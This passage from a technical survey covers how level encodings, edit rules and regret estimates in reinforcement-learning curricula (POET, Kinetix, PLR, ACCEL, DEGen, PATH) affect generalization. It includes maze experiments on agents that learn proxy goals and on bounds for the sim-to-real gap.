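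It is easy to miss that factors vary together, because each one can look well covered on its own. Under the two-position encoding, the cheese and the dish each appear on every part of the board, but always in the same position as each other. The encoding therefore includes only about one in 126 of their possible placements in a typical maze.

The continuity bound is most likely to help when an encoding leaves out levels because they exceed a size limit. If the level space includes trenches only up to 6 cm, a 6.5 cm trench is close to it, and the robot may cope. It is much harder to say how far a maze with a patrolling guard is from a static maze, or to argue that a policy's return changes smoothly between the two.

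More variety of one kind does not necessarily make up for a lack of another. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan, in which an agent combines and transforms objects to make a goal object. They can separately vary the map, the objects' identities and the recipe's *topology*, meaning which intermediate products the agent needs and in what order. In each experiment they trained agents on a chosen number of maps, object sets or topologies, then switched to new ones of the same type (10,000 for maps or object sets, 256 for topologies).

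The more the original tasks varied along any of the three axes, the less success dropped just after the switch. In a second test, agents returned to the original tasks after training on the new ones. They did better if the original tasks had included more topologies, but the number of maps or object sets made no visible difference. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse the same order of steps on a new map or with new objects, but needs a different order for each topology. The switch was always along the axis that had been varied, so the experiments did not test whether training on many maps prepares an agent for a new topology. The rules for combining two objects were also the same in every task, so even billions of Banyan tasks would not teach an agent to cope with a change in those rules.

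*Witness* (2026) reports a similar comparison in interactive puzzle games. Improvements from reinforcement learning carried over to unseen boards with the same rules. The paper concludes that training needs more variety in rules, not more boards. The comparison supports the claim about boards but does not test new rules. Most hand-built encodings fix the rules in the simulator's code, but in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* a level is a program that defines the rules of interaction.

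### From obstacle parameters to drawn terrain

Two experiments from 2019 and 2020 show what can happen when researchers replace a narrow encoding with a more expressive one. In the first, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated two-legged walker on two-dimensional obstacle courses. They call the numbers that describe a course its genes.

| Gene | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
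| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Surface roughness | Random, up to 0.6 | Random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

The encoding stores a lower and an upper bound for each of the first three genes, and the program draws the size of each obstacle from that interval. A course is therefore eight numbers, plus a seed that makes it reproducible. The walker's body and the basic shapes of the obstacles never change. Roughness is a single number, so the ground is equally rough throughout a course, apart from random detail.

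POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and builds up a population of courses, each with its own agent. It repeats three operations:

1. It randomly changes the genes of courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200. It keeps new courses on which the agent scores between 50 and 300, so that they are neither too hard nor too easy, and gives priority to the most novel.
2. It trains each agent on its own course.
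3. It tests whether an agent from one course would do better than the current agent on another, and if so replaces the current agent with a copy.

A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. The original system judged novelty by comparing the same hand-picked terrain features that made up the encoding, such as stump heights and gap widths.

In the second experiment, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the genes with a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a horizontal position $x$ and outputs the height of the ground there. Evaluating it at every position along the course produces the terrain. Each node applies a function such as a sine, a square or a sigmoid, and mutations change the network's weights or add nodes and connections. The first networks have no hidden nodes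 and often produce flat or sloping ground, while later ones produce more intricate shapes.

The network outputs one height for each $x$. In principle, a large enough network can produce any terrain of this kind at any resolution, but it can't represent a tunnel, an overhang or a rock that rolls when the walker steps on it. It also has no output for grip, so grip stays constant along every course.

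Terrain drawn by a network has no stump height or gap width to compare, so the 2020 system needed another measure of novelty. Wang and colleagues introduced the *Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization* (PATA-EC), which compares courses by how the existing agents perform on them:

1. Run every current and archived agent on the course and record its score.
2. Cut off scores below a lower bound or above an upper bound, so that differences among hopeless agents, or among fully competent ones, do not count.
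3. Replace the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the rank lists of two courses. A course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbours.

Suppose three agents have the ranks (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground. On a course with stumps, the order reverses to (−0.5, 0, 0.5), because the least efficient walker lifts its legs highest. The distance between the two courses is $\sqrt{1^2+0^2+1^2}\approx1.41$. If the agents rank the same on a third course as on flat ground, the distance between that course and flat ground is 0, however different the two look.

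PATA-EC works with any encoding, but it detects a difference between two levels only if the existing agents rank differently on them. If every mouse in the population sought the dish perfectly, the mice would tie both when the cheese and the dish were together and when they were apart. PATA-EC would therefore treat the two levels as identical, although the second exposes the wrong goal.

To measure progress over a whole run, Wang and colleagues counted the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved* (ANNECS). A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when judged against all the agents from the run so far, and if the system eventually solves it. In the original POET, the median count over five runs levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it grew almost linearly until the experiment ended at 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after about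 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the original encoding, which gradually ran out of new courses, and the later slowdown to harder courses that took longer to learn.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding, because Enhanced POET also changed the algorithm, using PATA-EC and a stricter rule for moving agents between courses. The original algorithm cannot be tested with the new encoding, since its novelty measure depends on features that a drawn landscape lacks. The most useful missing experiment is a 60,000-iteration run of the new algorithm with the original encoding, scored by ANNECS.

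Some partial evidence favours the encoding as the explanation. Wang and colleagues tested each change to the algorithm separately on the old encoding. PATA-EC matched the hand-made measure in the diversity and difficulty of its courses but needed about 82% more computation. The new transfer rule also matched the original results, with about 20% less computation. If the two effects multiply, the new algorithm would need $1.82\times0.80\approx1.46$ times as much computation on the old encoding, so the algorithm is unlikely to explain growth that lasted at least three times as long. This evidence is indirect because Wang and colleagues ranked courses by difficulty in these tests and did not report ANNECS.

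The ANNECS count also depends on the agents. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, kept the CPPN terrain and changed the walkers' neural networks. With two layers of 40 nodes, the size used in both POET experiments, growth in ANNECS slowed after about 13,000 iterations. With two layers of 20 nodes, the count was much lower. The best-performing agents had networks that could grow during training, and the count for these agents kept rising steadily. Each method had only two runs, and the agents with growing networks used more simulation. Even so, the result shows that limited agents can also cause a plateau in ANNECS, so a plateau does not prove that an encoding has run out of new levels.

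Each POET agent trains on its own course, and Wang and colleagues found that the agents tended to specialize. A high ANNECS count therefore shows that the system kept producing new problems that some agent could solve, but it is not a robustness result because it does not bound any one policy's regret over the level space. Wang and colleagues also expect new obstacle courses to run out eventually, even when a CPPN generates them.

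### Bodies, joints and motors

POET varies the ground but keeps the walker fixed. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses a much broader encoding, in which a level is a complete two-dimensional mechanical scene made of circles, convex polygons, joints that connect two shapes, and thrusters that push a shape. Each shape has properties such as position, velocity, density and friction, and some joints have motors. A physics engine simulates the scene from this starting state, while the agent controls the motors and thrusters.

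These parts can make a car, a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander. Unlike the maze grid, Kinetix can also include moving obstacles, such as an arm that sweeps across the agent's path, because a joint's motor can run permanently without the agent's control.

In every level, the agent's goal is to make a green shape touch a blue one. It gets a reward of 1 for doing so and −1 if the green shape touches a red one. A smaller reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together helps it learn.

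Most random combinations of parts are useless for training because they produce levels that are either trivial or unsolvable. The Kinetix generator therefore puts exactly one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster that the agent can control in every level. It is designed to avoid placing shapes on top of one another, and it rejects any level that is solved when the agent does nothing. It does not remove unsolvable levels, because checking whether a level can be solved is usually intractable. Matthews and colleagues dealt with these during training by prioritizing levels that the agent solved sometimes but not always.

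Agents trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels were tested on 74 handmade levels in three sizes. They solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones without having seen them before. On the large levels, they improved slowly and unevenly. An agent trained on unfiltered random large levels did worse on the handmade ones than an agent that acted at random.

All 74 test levels are within the Kinetix level space, so they test shift within that space. The agents observe the whole scene, so the regret floor is zero in principle and their failures reflect imperfect training.

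Broad training can help an agent learn a level that it fails to learn by training on that level alone. In one handmade level, a car has to reverse away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the goal. The agent trained on random levels reached it in about 5% of attempts without having seen the level, often enough that a little further training made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues found this pattern in only 2 of the 74 levels.

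Later work suggests that the weak results on larger levels came partly from the learning algorithm. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with standard settings stopped improving on Kinetix before ten billion steps. Running more than a million simulations in parallel kept performance rising up to a trillion steps. The earlier plateau therefore did not show that agents had learned all they could from the levels the encoding can produce.

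In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) kept the rule for choosing levels and the amount of simulation the same, but limited the size of the network's weights and changed how it learned to predict returns. Agents improved at all three level sizes, and on large levels, limiting the weights accounted for most of the gain in return. This shows that agents can perform better with the same encoding, though Obando-Ceron and colleagues caution that it does not prove that growing weights caused the original failures.

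All four kinds of omission remain in Kinetix. The goal rule never varies. A large level has at most 12 polygons, 4 circles, 6 joints and 2 thrusters, and the agent can control no more than four motors, as *DeepPHY* (2025) notes. The standard description of a polygon allows only four corners, so more complicated rigid shapes must be built from several pieces.

The way Kinetix calculates friction also ties together factors that can vary separately in reality. Each shape has one friction coefficient, and the engine combines those of two touching shapes, $A$ and $B$, as

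$$\mu_{AB}=\sqrt{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2}.$$

It follows that for any four shapes,

$$\mu_{AB}^2+\mu_{CD}^2=\mu_{AC}^2+\mu_{BD}^2,$$

because both sides are the sum of the same four squares. Suppose that $A$ grips $B$ and $C$ grips $D$, both with a friction of 1. The left side is 2, so $A$ on $C$ and $B$ on $D$ cannot both be slippery. If each had a friction of 0.1, the right side would be only 0.02. Real friction depends on the pair of materials and need not obey this equation, but no choice of coefficients in Kinetix can break it.

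The engine simulates only rigid bodies in a plane. A walking robot can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways, and it never has to handle cloth, liquid or flexible parts. Matthews and colleagues say the engine is not meant for training robots for the real world, because it works in only two dimensions.

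## Which levels the training process actually reaches

Separate coordinates for the cheese and the dish help only if training produces levels where the two are apart. Suppose a generator uses the three-position encoding but separates the cheese from the dish in only one level in ten million. A run that draws 1.6 million levels, as the domain randomization runs of Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, has about an 85% chance of producing no such level. If the rate is one in 100,000, the run will almost certainly include some, but only about 16.

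Let $S$ be the set of levels that the random generator can draw. Some methods also edit levels, and $\theta\to\theta'$ means that an edit can turn $\theta$ into $\theta'$. The levels that training could ever reach are then

$$R=\{\theta'\in\Theta:\ \theta_0\to\theta_1\to\dots\to\theta'\ \text{for some}\ \theta_0\in S\},$$

where the chain can have any length, including zero. An adversary that searched $R$ perfectly would find the policy's worst regret in $R$, which can be much lower than its worst regret in $\Theta$, as it is for the dish-seeking mouse if the cheese is on the dish in every level of $R$. A real run reaches only part of $R$, and the method for choosing levels determines which part.

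### Trained teachers, replay and editing

Dennis and colleagues based the algorithm *PAIRED* (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) on their game between a student, an antagonist and a teacher. The teacher is a neural network that outputs the parameters of a level. The student and the antagonist each play several episodes in that level, and PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.

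The teacher can in principle produce any level to which its network gives a positive probability, but in practice it mostly produces levels like those that recently scored well. It gets one score per finished level, which does not show which wall made the level hard. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) adds that a teacher that learns only through gradient updates responds slowly when the student changes. In that paper's car-racing simulator, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

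The later paper *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) presents a method for training a teacher when the student can practise in only a few environments. This teacher has more information: it sees the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels and uses them to pick the next training level. The program samples the evaluation levels at random, so they could easily include no revealing level, in which case the teacher couldn't tell a cheese-seeking student from a dish-seeking one. Li and colleagues justify using a finite set by assuming that a small change in the parameters has a small effect on performance, but moving the dish one square away from the cheese violates that assumption.

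*Robust prioritized level replay* (robust PLR), from the 2021 paper, uses a store of levels rather than a teacher network, and switches at random between exploring and replaying. When it explores, it draws new levels from the random generator, runs the student in them without training it, and stores the levels with the highest estimated regret. When it replays, it trains the student on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. All of its levels come from the generator, so $R=S$. Robust PLR can replay a rare level many times once the generator has produced it, but it cannot make the generator produce one.

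Highly structured levels are rare in this sense. In the mouse's maze, each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. A wall that crosses from left to right with exactly one gap appears in about one level in 130,000, and two such walls appear in about one in 38 billion. A run with a few million draws will produce some mazes with one long wall but almost certainly none with two.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with *ACCEL* (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). After the student trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing blocks, and stores the new version if its estimated regret is high. It can keep a half-finished wall that already makes the maze harder and extend it later, so it can reach levels connected to $S$ by a chain of edits, as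 long as the intermediate levels have high enough estimated regret to stay in the store. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL soon trained its students on mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than PAIRED or robust PLR did. It has since become a standard baseline for new methods.

Parker-Holder and colleagues assume that similar levels have similar regret, so that a small change to a high-regret level often produces another high-regret level. Mead and colleagues show how this can fail, using a maze that contains a key and a locked door. As long as there is another route to the goal, the agent can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall. Regret then doesn't reflect whether an edit has brought the maze closer to one where the agent needs the key, so ACCEL finds such a maze only by chance.

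### Three mazes with rare revealing levels

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how rare revealing levels can become before each method fails. They used three tasks, all in 13-by-13 mazes:

- *Cheese in the corner.* The cheese is in the top-left corner in harmless levels and anywhere in the maze in revealing ones. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- *Cheese on a dish.* This is the task from the earlier sections, where the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
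- *Keys and chests.* The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Harmless levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

The training generator drew a revealing level with probability $\alpha$ and a harmless one otherwise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ and added 0 and 1 as baselines. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests, and tested it on 256 revealing levels. They compared domain randomization and two UED methods, robust PLR and ACCEL. They ran each UED method with a practical regret estimate and, separately, with an *oracle*, a program that calculates the best possible return exactly. In these main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed whether a level was revealing.

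Agents trained with domain randomization learned the intended goal only when revealing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. With smaller shares, they still did well in harmless levels. In revealing levels they could get around the maze but pursued the wrong goal, going to the corner or the dish, or carrying more keys than they could use.

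In the dish task, a 0.1% share of revealing levels was too little for domain randomization after 200 million steps, even though a run of that length draws about 1,600 of them. Revealing levels therefore have to make up enough of the student's experience to change what it learns, not just appear a few times. With longer training, domain randomization gradually recovered at 0.1%, but at lower shares it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the UED methods did after 200 million.

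The UED methods still worked when revealing levels were much rarer, with an exception in the keys task. In the corner task, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were revealing, and some did so at lower shares. Robust PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust overall. ACCEL with the oracle succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

At 0.001%, the generator gives ACCEL only about 16 revealing levels in 200 million training steps. ACCEL can succeed with so few because edited copies of a revealing level are also revealing and can spread through its store of 4,096 levels. With $\alpha=0$, ACCEL had no revealing levels to copy, and every method failed.

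In a variant of the corner task, the revealing levels used in training had the cheese only in a small region around the corner, while the test put it anywhere. Some UED agents still learned to go to the cheese, but domain randomization did badly for every size of region. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, several UED agents failed in some positions although they succeeded in most others.

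### Changing only the edit rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared four versions of ACCEL. All four apply 12 small edits to a level but differ in whether the edits can turn a harmless level into a revealing one. The last two columns of the table follow from the rules for the dish task.

| Edit rule | What the edits do | Chance that an edited copy of a revealing level is revealing, if $\alpha=0.1\%$ | Creates revealing levels if $\alpha=0$ |
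| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserving | All 12 change only walls or the mouse's start | 100% | No |
| Mixed | Each edit has a 1-in-12 chance of resetting the level to revealing or harmless at the generator's rates | About 35% | No |
| Resetting | 11 preserving edits, then one reset at the generator's rates | 0.1% | No |
| Unrestricted | 11 preserving edits, then the cheese and dish each move to a random square | About 99% | Yes |

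Unrestricted edits filled the store with revealing levels at every $\alpha$, with either regret estimate. ACCEL could therefore learn the intended goal even at $\alpha = 0$, where its generator never drew a revealing level. Among the other three rules, preserving edits did best, followed by mixed edits and then resetting edits. Resetting edits can create a revealing level when $\alpha$ is positive, which preserving edits never can, but they almost always remove the revealing feature from a level that has it. When revealing levels are rare, keeping the ones that turn up helps more than occasionally creating new ones.

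This is the cleanest available test of whether the range of levels limits robustness. Unlike the comparison between POET and Enhanced POET, it changes only the edit rule and keeps the encoding, reward, network, generator and amount of training the same. With $\alpha=0$, preserving edits confine $R$ to harmless levels, while unrestricted edits extend it to revealing ones.

The runs with $\alpha=0$ and preserving edits also show what the two-position encoding would do, because the student's experience would be the same.

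The unrestricted rule makes the search easy, because a single edit separates the cheese from the dish about 99% of the time. Its success shows that access to revealing levels can correct the wrong goal, but not that a search could find such levels if they were rare among the possible edits. In the dish task, a developer could write the rule without suspecting the proxy goal, since it moves the objects at random. The rule for keys and chests requires more insight, because the edit makes either keys or chests scarce, with equal probability.

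### How errors in the regret estimate misdirect the search

A revealing level that appears during training helps only if the program detects its high regret. In the corner and dish tasks, the oracle calculates the best possible return from the length of the shortest path to the cheese. For keys and chests, it has to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and three chests.

The practical estimate in these experiments is the highest return that any version of the student has ever achieved in the level, minus the current version's average return. Suppose a level is solvable, success is worth 1, and the student succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $k$ independent attempts. The true regret is $1-p$. The highest return is 1 unless all $k$ attempts fail, so the estimate is on average

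$$1-(1-p)^k-p .$$

PAIRED's estimate has the same form when the antagonist is no better than the student. The table gives values for ten attempts, with a third score, $p(1-p)$, for comparison.

| Success rate $p$ | True regret | Average estimate after 10 attempts | $p(1-p)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
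| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is accurate for levels the student often solves and least accurate for levels it never solves. A mouse that always goes to the dish has a success rate of 0 in most revealing levels. If no earlier version of the student reached the cheese in such a level either, the level gets the same score as one where walls block every path to the cheese.

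A similar error explains the exception in the keys task. Chests are scarce in revealing levels, so a student rarely collects many of them by luck, and its best return stays well below what is possible. For example, a student that has never opened more than one of three chests and averages 0.8 has an estimated regret of 0.2, although its true regret may be above 2. With this estimate, the UED methods did not select revealing levels more often than the generator drew them. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that its flexibility became a disadvantage. An editing method makes variants of any level that scores highly, even by mistake. ACCEL solved the same task with the oracle at every positive $\alpha$ tested, so the estimate caused the failure, not the edits.

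Two other common estimates use the student's *value network*, which predicts the return from each state $s$. Write this prediction as $\hat V(s)$. *Maximum Monte Carlo* averages the gap between the best return achieved in the level and $\hat V(s_t)$ over the $T$ steps of an episode. *Positive value loss* measures how far the student exceeds the network's predictions:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\!\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big),\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

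$\delta_t$ is the surprise at step $t$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later surprises. Because the formula replaces negative totals with 0, an unexpected failure adds nothing to the score.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates in JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots navigate by laser distance readings. They ran a PLR-trained agent on random levels and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They then compared each level's scores with $p(1-p)$, which they call *learnability*. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and it equals the average estimate derived above for $k=2$. Maximum Monte Carlo scores did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly, but its scores varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often got high priority.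 Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is the value network, which has trouble predicting returns when the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

In the JaxNav experiments, existing UED methods either failed to beat domain randomization or needed a lot of tuning to do so. In the domains where true regret could be computed, however, training on it did far better than domain randomization. This agrees with the oracle results in the mazes, where the search also worked much better when it had the right score.

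An alternative, *sampling for learnability*, uses the agent's success rates directly to choose training levels. With the default settings, the program tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, it trains on batches that are half stored levels and half new random ones, then repeats the test. The method beat robust PLR and ACCEL in four domains, including when each agent was tested on the levels it did worst on out of 10,000 random solvable ones.

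Sampling for learnability can still select only levels that the random generator draws. It also misses firmly established wrong goals. A mouse that always seeks the dish succeeds in every solvable harmless level and fails in most revealing ones, so learnability is 0 in both cases. The method can correct the mouse only while it still sometimes reaches the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether learnability-based training prevents misgeneralization.

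### Building the level while the agent moves

The 2026 work of Mead and colleagues tries to improve both the teacher and its score. Their method, *DEGen* (Dynamic Environment Generation), starts with an empty level. Whenever the student sees new squares, the teacher fills them in, and then the student makes its next move. The teacher therefore gets feedback throughout the episode. If it acts at student steps $\tau_1<\tau_2<\dots$ and $G_t$ is the regret estimate at step $t$, the reward for its $i$-th action is

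$$\frac1T\sum_{t=\tau_i}^{\tau_{i+1}-1}G_t .$$

The DEGen teacher is rewarded soon after it places a wall that confuses the student, while a PAIRED-style teacher gets no score until it has finished the level. DEGen also doesn't build parts of the level that the student never sees. Because the student moves partly at random, it explores different places, which leads the teacher to build more varied levels.

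The second change is a new estimate, *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), which looks for episodes that began to go well and then went wrong. For a stretch of $n$ steps from step $t$, it computes

$$\max_{0\le m\le n}\Big(\sum_{j<m}\gamma^j r_{t+j}+\gamma^m\hat V(s_{t+m})\Big)-\Big(\sum_{j<n}\gamma^j r_{t+j}+\gamma^n\hat V(s_{t+n})\Big).$$

The first term is the highest return the student could expect at any point in the stretch, and the second is what it could expect at the end. MNA combines stretches of different lengths and averages over the episode. Suppose the value network predicts 0.5 at the start and 0.8 once the goal comes into view, but the student then runs out of time and gets 0. Ignoring discounting, the difference over the whole episode is 0.8. Positive value loss with $\lambda=0.95$ is 0, because the final drop outweighs the earlier rise in predicted value.

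Mead and colleagues tested these ideas in ordinary mazes and in mazes with a key and a locked door, running each method eight times. In ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, DEGen started more slowly than the replay methods but finally matched or slightly outperformed them. A teacher that built each level in advance did much worse than every other method, mainly because its levels lacked variety. In the key mazes, DEGen did best, followed by Robust PLR with MNA. Robust PLR did extremely badly with either of the older estimates, and sampling for learnability also did poorly.

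The gap widened when the training mazes grew to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 squares. All methods did worse, but DEGen clearly outperformed robust PLR and ACCEL, even when those two used MNA. Random mazes rarely force the student to use the key, and Mead and colleagues argue that mazes that do are even harder to find by sampling at larger sizes. DEGen takes about four times as long to train, so replay may still be the better choice for small mazes.

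DEGen has to identify which parameters determine what the student is about to see, which is simple in a grid but hard in a three-dimensional game or a robot simulator. DEGen also relies on the student having a limited view. The cheese-seeking mouse sees its whole maze at once, so DEGen would have to build the entire maze before the first move and would lose its main advantage.

MNA still has the blind spot for wrong goals. The value network can overestimate what is possible in an unsolvable level, so Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 if the student has never solved the level. A revealing level in which the mouse has always gone to the dish would also score 0.

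### Following a graph of edits

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges levels in a graph whose arrows lead from each level to slightly harder ones. Its method, *PATH*, follows many routes through the graph at once. In a 15-by-15 maze, a route starts in an empty room, and each step adds one to five blocks, up to 60. PATH moves to the next level once the student's average return reaches 0.7, and it drops the route if the student hasn't reached that after 25 rounds of training on the same level. It picks routes at random at first and later concentrates on those with high positive value loss.

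Liu and Chen modelled the graph on ACCEL's edits, so the two methods could in principle reach the same levels. They also used POET's two-legged walker. After 20,000 updates, the agents solved the following shares of the test levels, averaged over five runs.

| Test levels | Domain randomization | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 random mazes | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
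| 10 handmade mazes | 66% | 79% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,000 random walker courses, full ranges | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 1,000 random walker courses, narrower ranges | 4% | 10% | 28% | 55% |

The methods perform almost equally well on random mazes, because domain randomization trains on mazes of that kind. It fails a third of the time on the handmade mazes, which have more structure. Many courses in the walker's full ranges are probably impossible, so Liu and Chen repeated the test with the upper limits cut to about 60% of their original values.

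In the mazes, PATH never left its random phase during the 20,000 updates, so it achieved these results without a regret estimate. In a shorter run of 10,000 updates, the random phase alone solved 70% of the handmade mazes, compared with 56% for ACCEL and 76% for PATH with both phases. Most of PATH's gain over ACCEL in that run came from waiting until the student had mastered a level before making it harder. This rule also means that if the student cannot master a level, PATH does not continue to the harder ones beyond it, although it may reach some of them by another route.

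The graph does not have to be exactly right. Liu and Chen replaced some of the steps along arrows with jumps to random levels and again trained for 10,000 updates. With 30% random jumps, PATH solved 53% of the handmade mazes, about the same as ACCEL. With 50% random jumps, it solved 43%. On the walker courses, it still beat ACCEL with 30% random jumps and roughly matched it with 50%.

All of this requires parameters that a program can adjust in small steps. Procgen games set theirs from a seed and don't expose them. Liu and Chen tested this case with Leaper, a Procgen game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They sampled 300 levels and used a modified version of Procgen to read four hidden quantities: the top speeds of the cars and logs, and the numbers of road and water lanes. They divided each quantity into three bands, which gave $3^4=81$ groups of levels, and drew arrows from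 each group to the groups that were one band harder in one quantity and the same in the others.

On 100 new levels, PATH solved 66%, domain randomization 57%, ACCEL 51% and PLR 45%. The standard errors were 4 percentage points for PATH and 13 for domain randomization, so five runs are too few to establish that PATH is better than domain randomization. Liu and Chen expect that measurements of the visible game could replace the hidden parameters. Those measurements would help sort the levels but would not let PATH build new ones. If none of the 300 levels combines fast cars with slow logs, PATH cannot train the frog on that combination.

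## What sim-to-real theory assumes about the simulator

A robot's deployment level is a physical system whose exact friction, motor strength and payload nobody knows. The *sim-to-real gap* is the trained policy's regret in this level, which is how much less return it earns there than the best policy for that level. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) proves bounds on this gap for policies trained only in simulation. The bounds assume that some setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the real system exactly, and much of the later work keeps that assumption.

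### A known set with an unknown member

Chen and colleagues represent the simulator as a set $\mathcal U$ of environments with the same states, actions, rewards, starting state and episode length $H$. The environments differ only in their dynamics, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Each environment corresponds to one setting of parameters such as friction or wind speed, so $\mathcal U$ plays the role of the level space $\Theta$.

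One member, $\mathcal M^*$, is the real system. The agent can practise in every member without limit, but nobody tells it which one is real. If $V_{\mathcal M}(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal M$, the gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_{\mathcal M^*}(\pi')-V_{\mathcal M^*}(\pi).$$

Each reward is between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, so the gap is at most $H$. If the gap grows in proportion to $H$, the robot loses reward at a constant rate however long it runs. If the gap grows more slowly, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

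Training draws a member of $\mathcal U$ at random for each episode. The theory assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average return over these draws, which real training only approximates.

That policy generally needs memory. Suppose a lamp has two buttons. In environment 1, the left button turns the lamp on and the right turns it off, and in environment 2 they are reversed. The lamp starts off, and the agent presses one button per step and earns 1 for every step with the lamp on. If the agent sees only whether the lamp is on and remembers nothing, no rule for choosing buttons keeps the lamp on more than half the time in both environments. An agent with memory can press the left button once and learn from the result which environment it is in. Over 1,000 steps its gap is at most 1, while the gap for an agent without memory is about 500 or more in at least one environment.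 In practice, developers often provide this memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

Memory helps the agent only by letting it tell the members of $\mathcal U$ apart. If $\mathcal U$ contains only environment 1 and the real lamp's buttons are reversed, a policy that always presses left is optimal in training but gets no reward on the real lamp.

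Chen and colleagues support the membership assumption by saying that engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine first, so that its randomized versions can cover real-world variation. Calibration makes membership more plausible but doesn't establish it for a particular robot.

### How the gap grows with the length of an episode

The bounds also assume that the best route from any state to any other takes at most $D$ steps on average, where $D$ is the *diameter* of the environment. For the lamp, $D=1$.

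Suppose first that $\mathcal U$ contains $M$ environments and that they are *$\delta$-separated*. This means that for any two of them, there is some state and action at which their next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$ in total. With $S$ states, the trained policy then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(\frac{D M^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. The bound is *polylogarithmic* in $H$: it contains $H$ only inside logarithms, so making the episode ten times longer adds little.

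To prove this, Chen and colleagues construct a different policy whose behaviour they can analyse. It takes two environments from its list of candidates, goes to the state and action where their predictions differ most, and repeats that action until the results fit one better than the other. It then drops the worse fit. After at most $M-1$ rounds one candidate is left, and the policy acts optimally for that environment. This policy's gap is small in every member of $\mathcal U$, so its average gap is small. The trained policy has the highest average return of all policies, so its average gap is no larger. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened a step in this argument, which reduced the dependence on $M$ and $H$ to $M^3\log(MH)$.

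If some environments in the set are nearly identical, the agent may never find out which one it is in. The bound for a finite set without separation is

$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right),$$

which grows roughly like $\sqrt H$.

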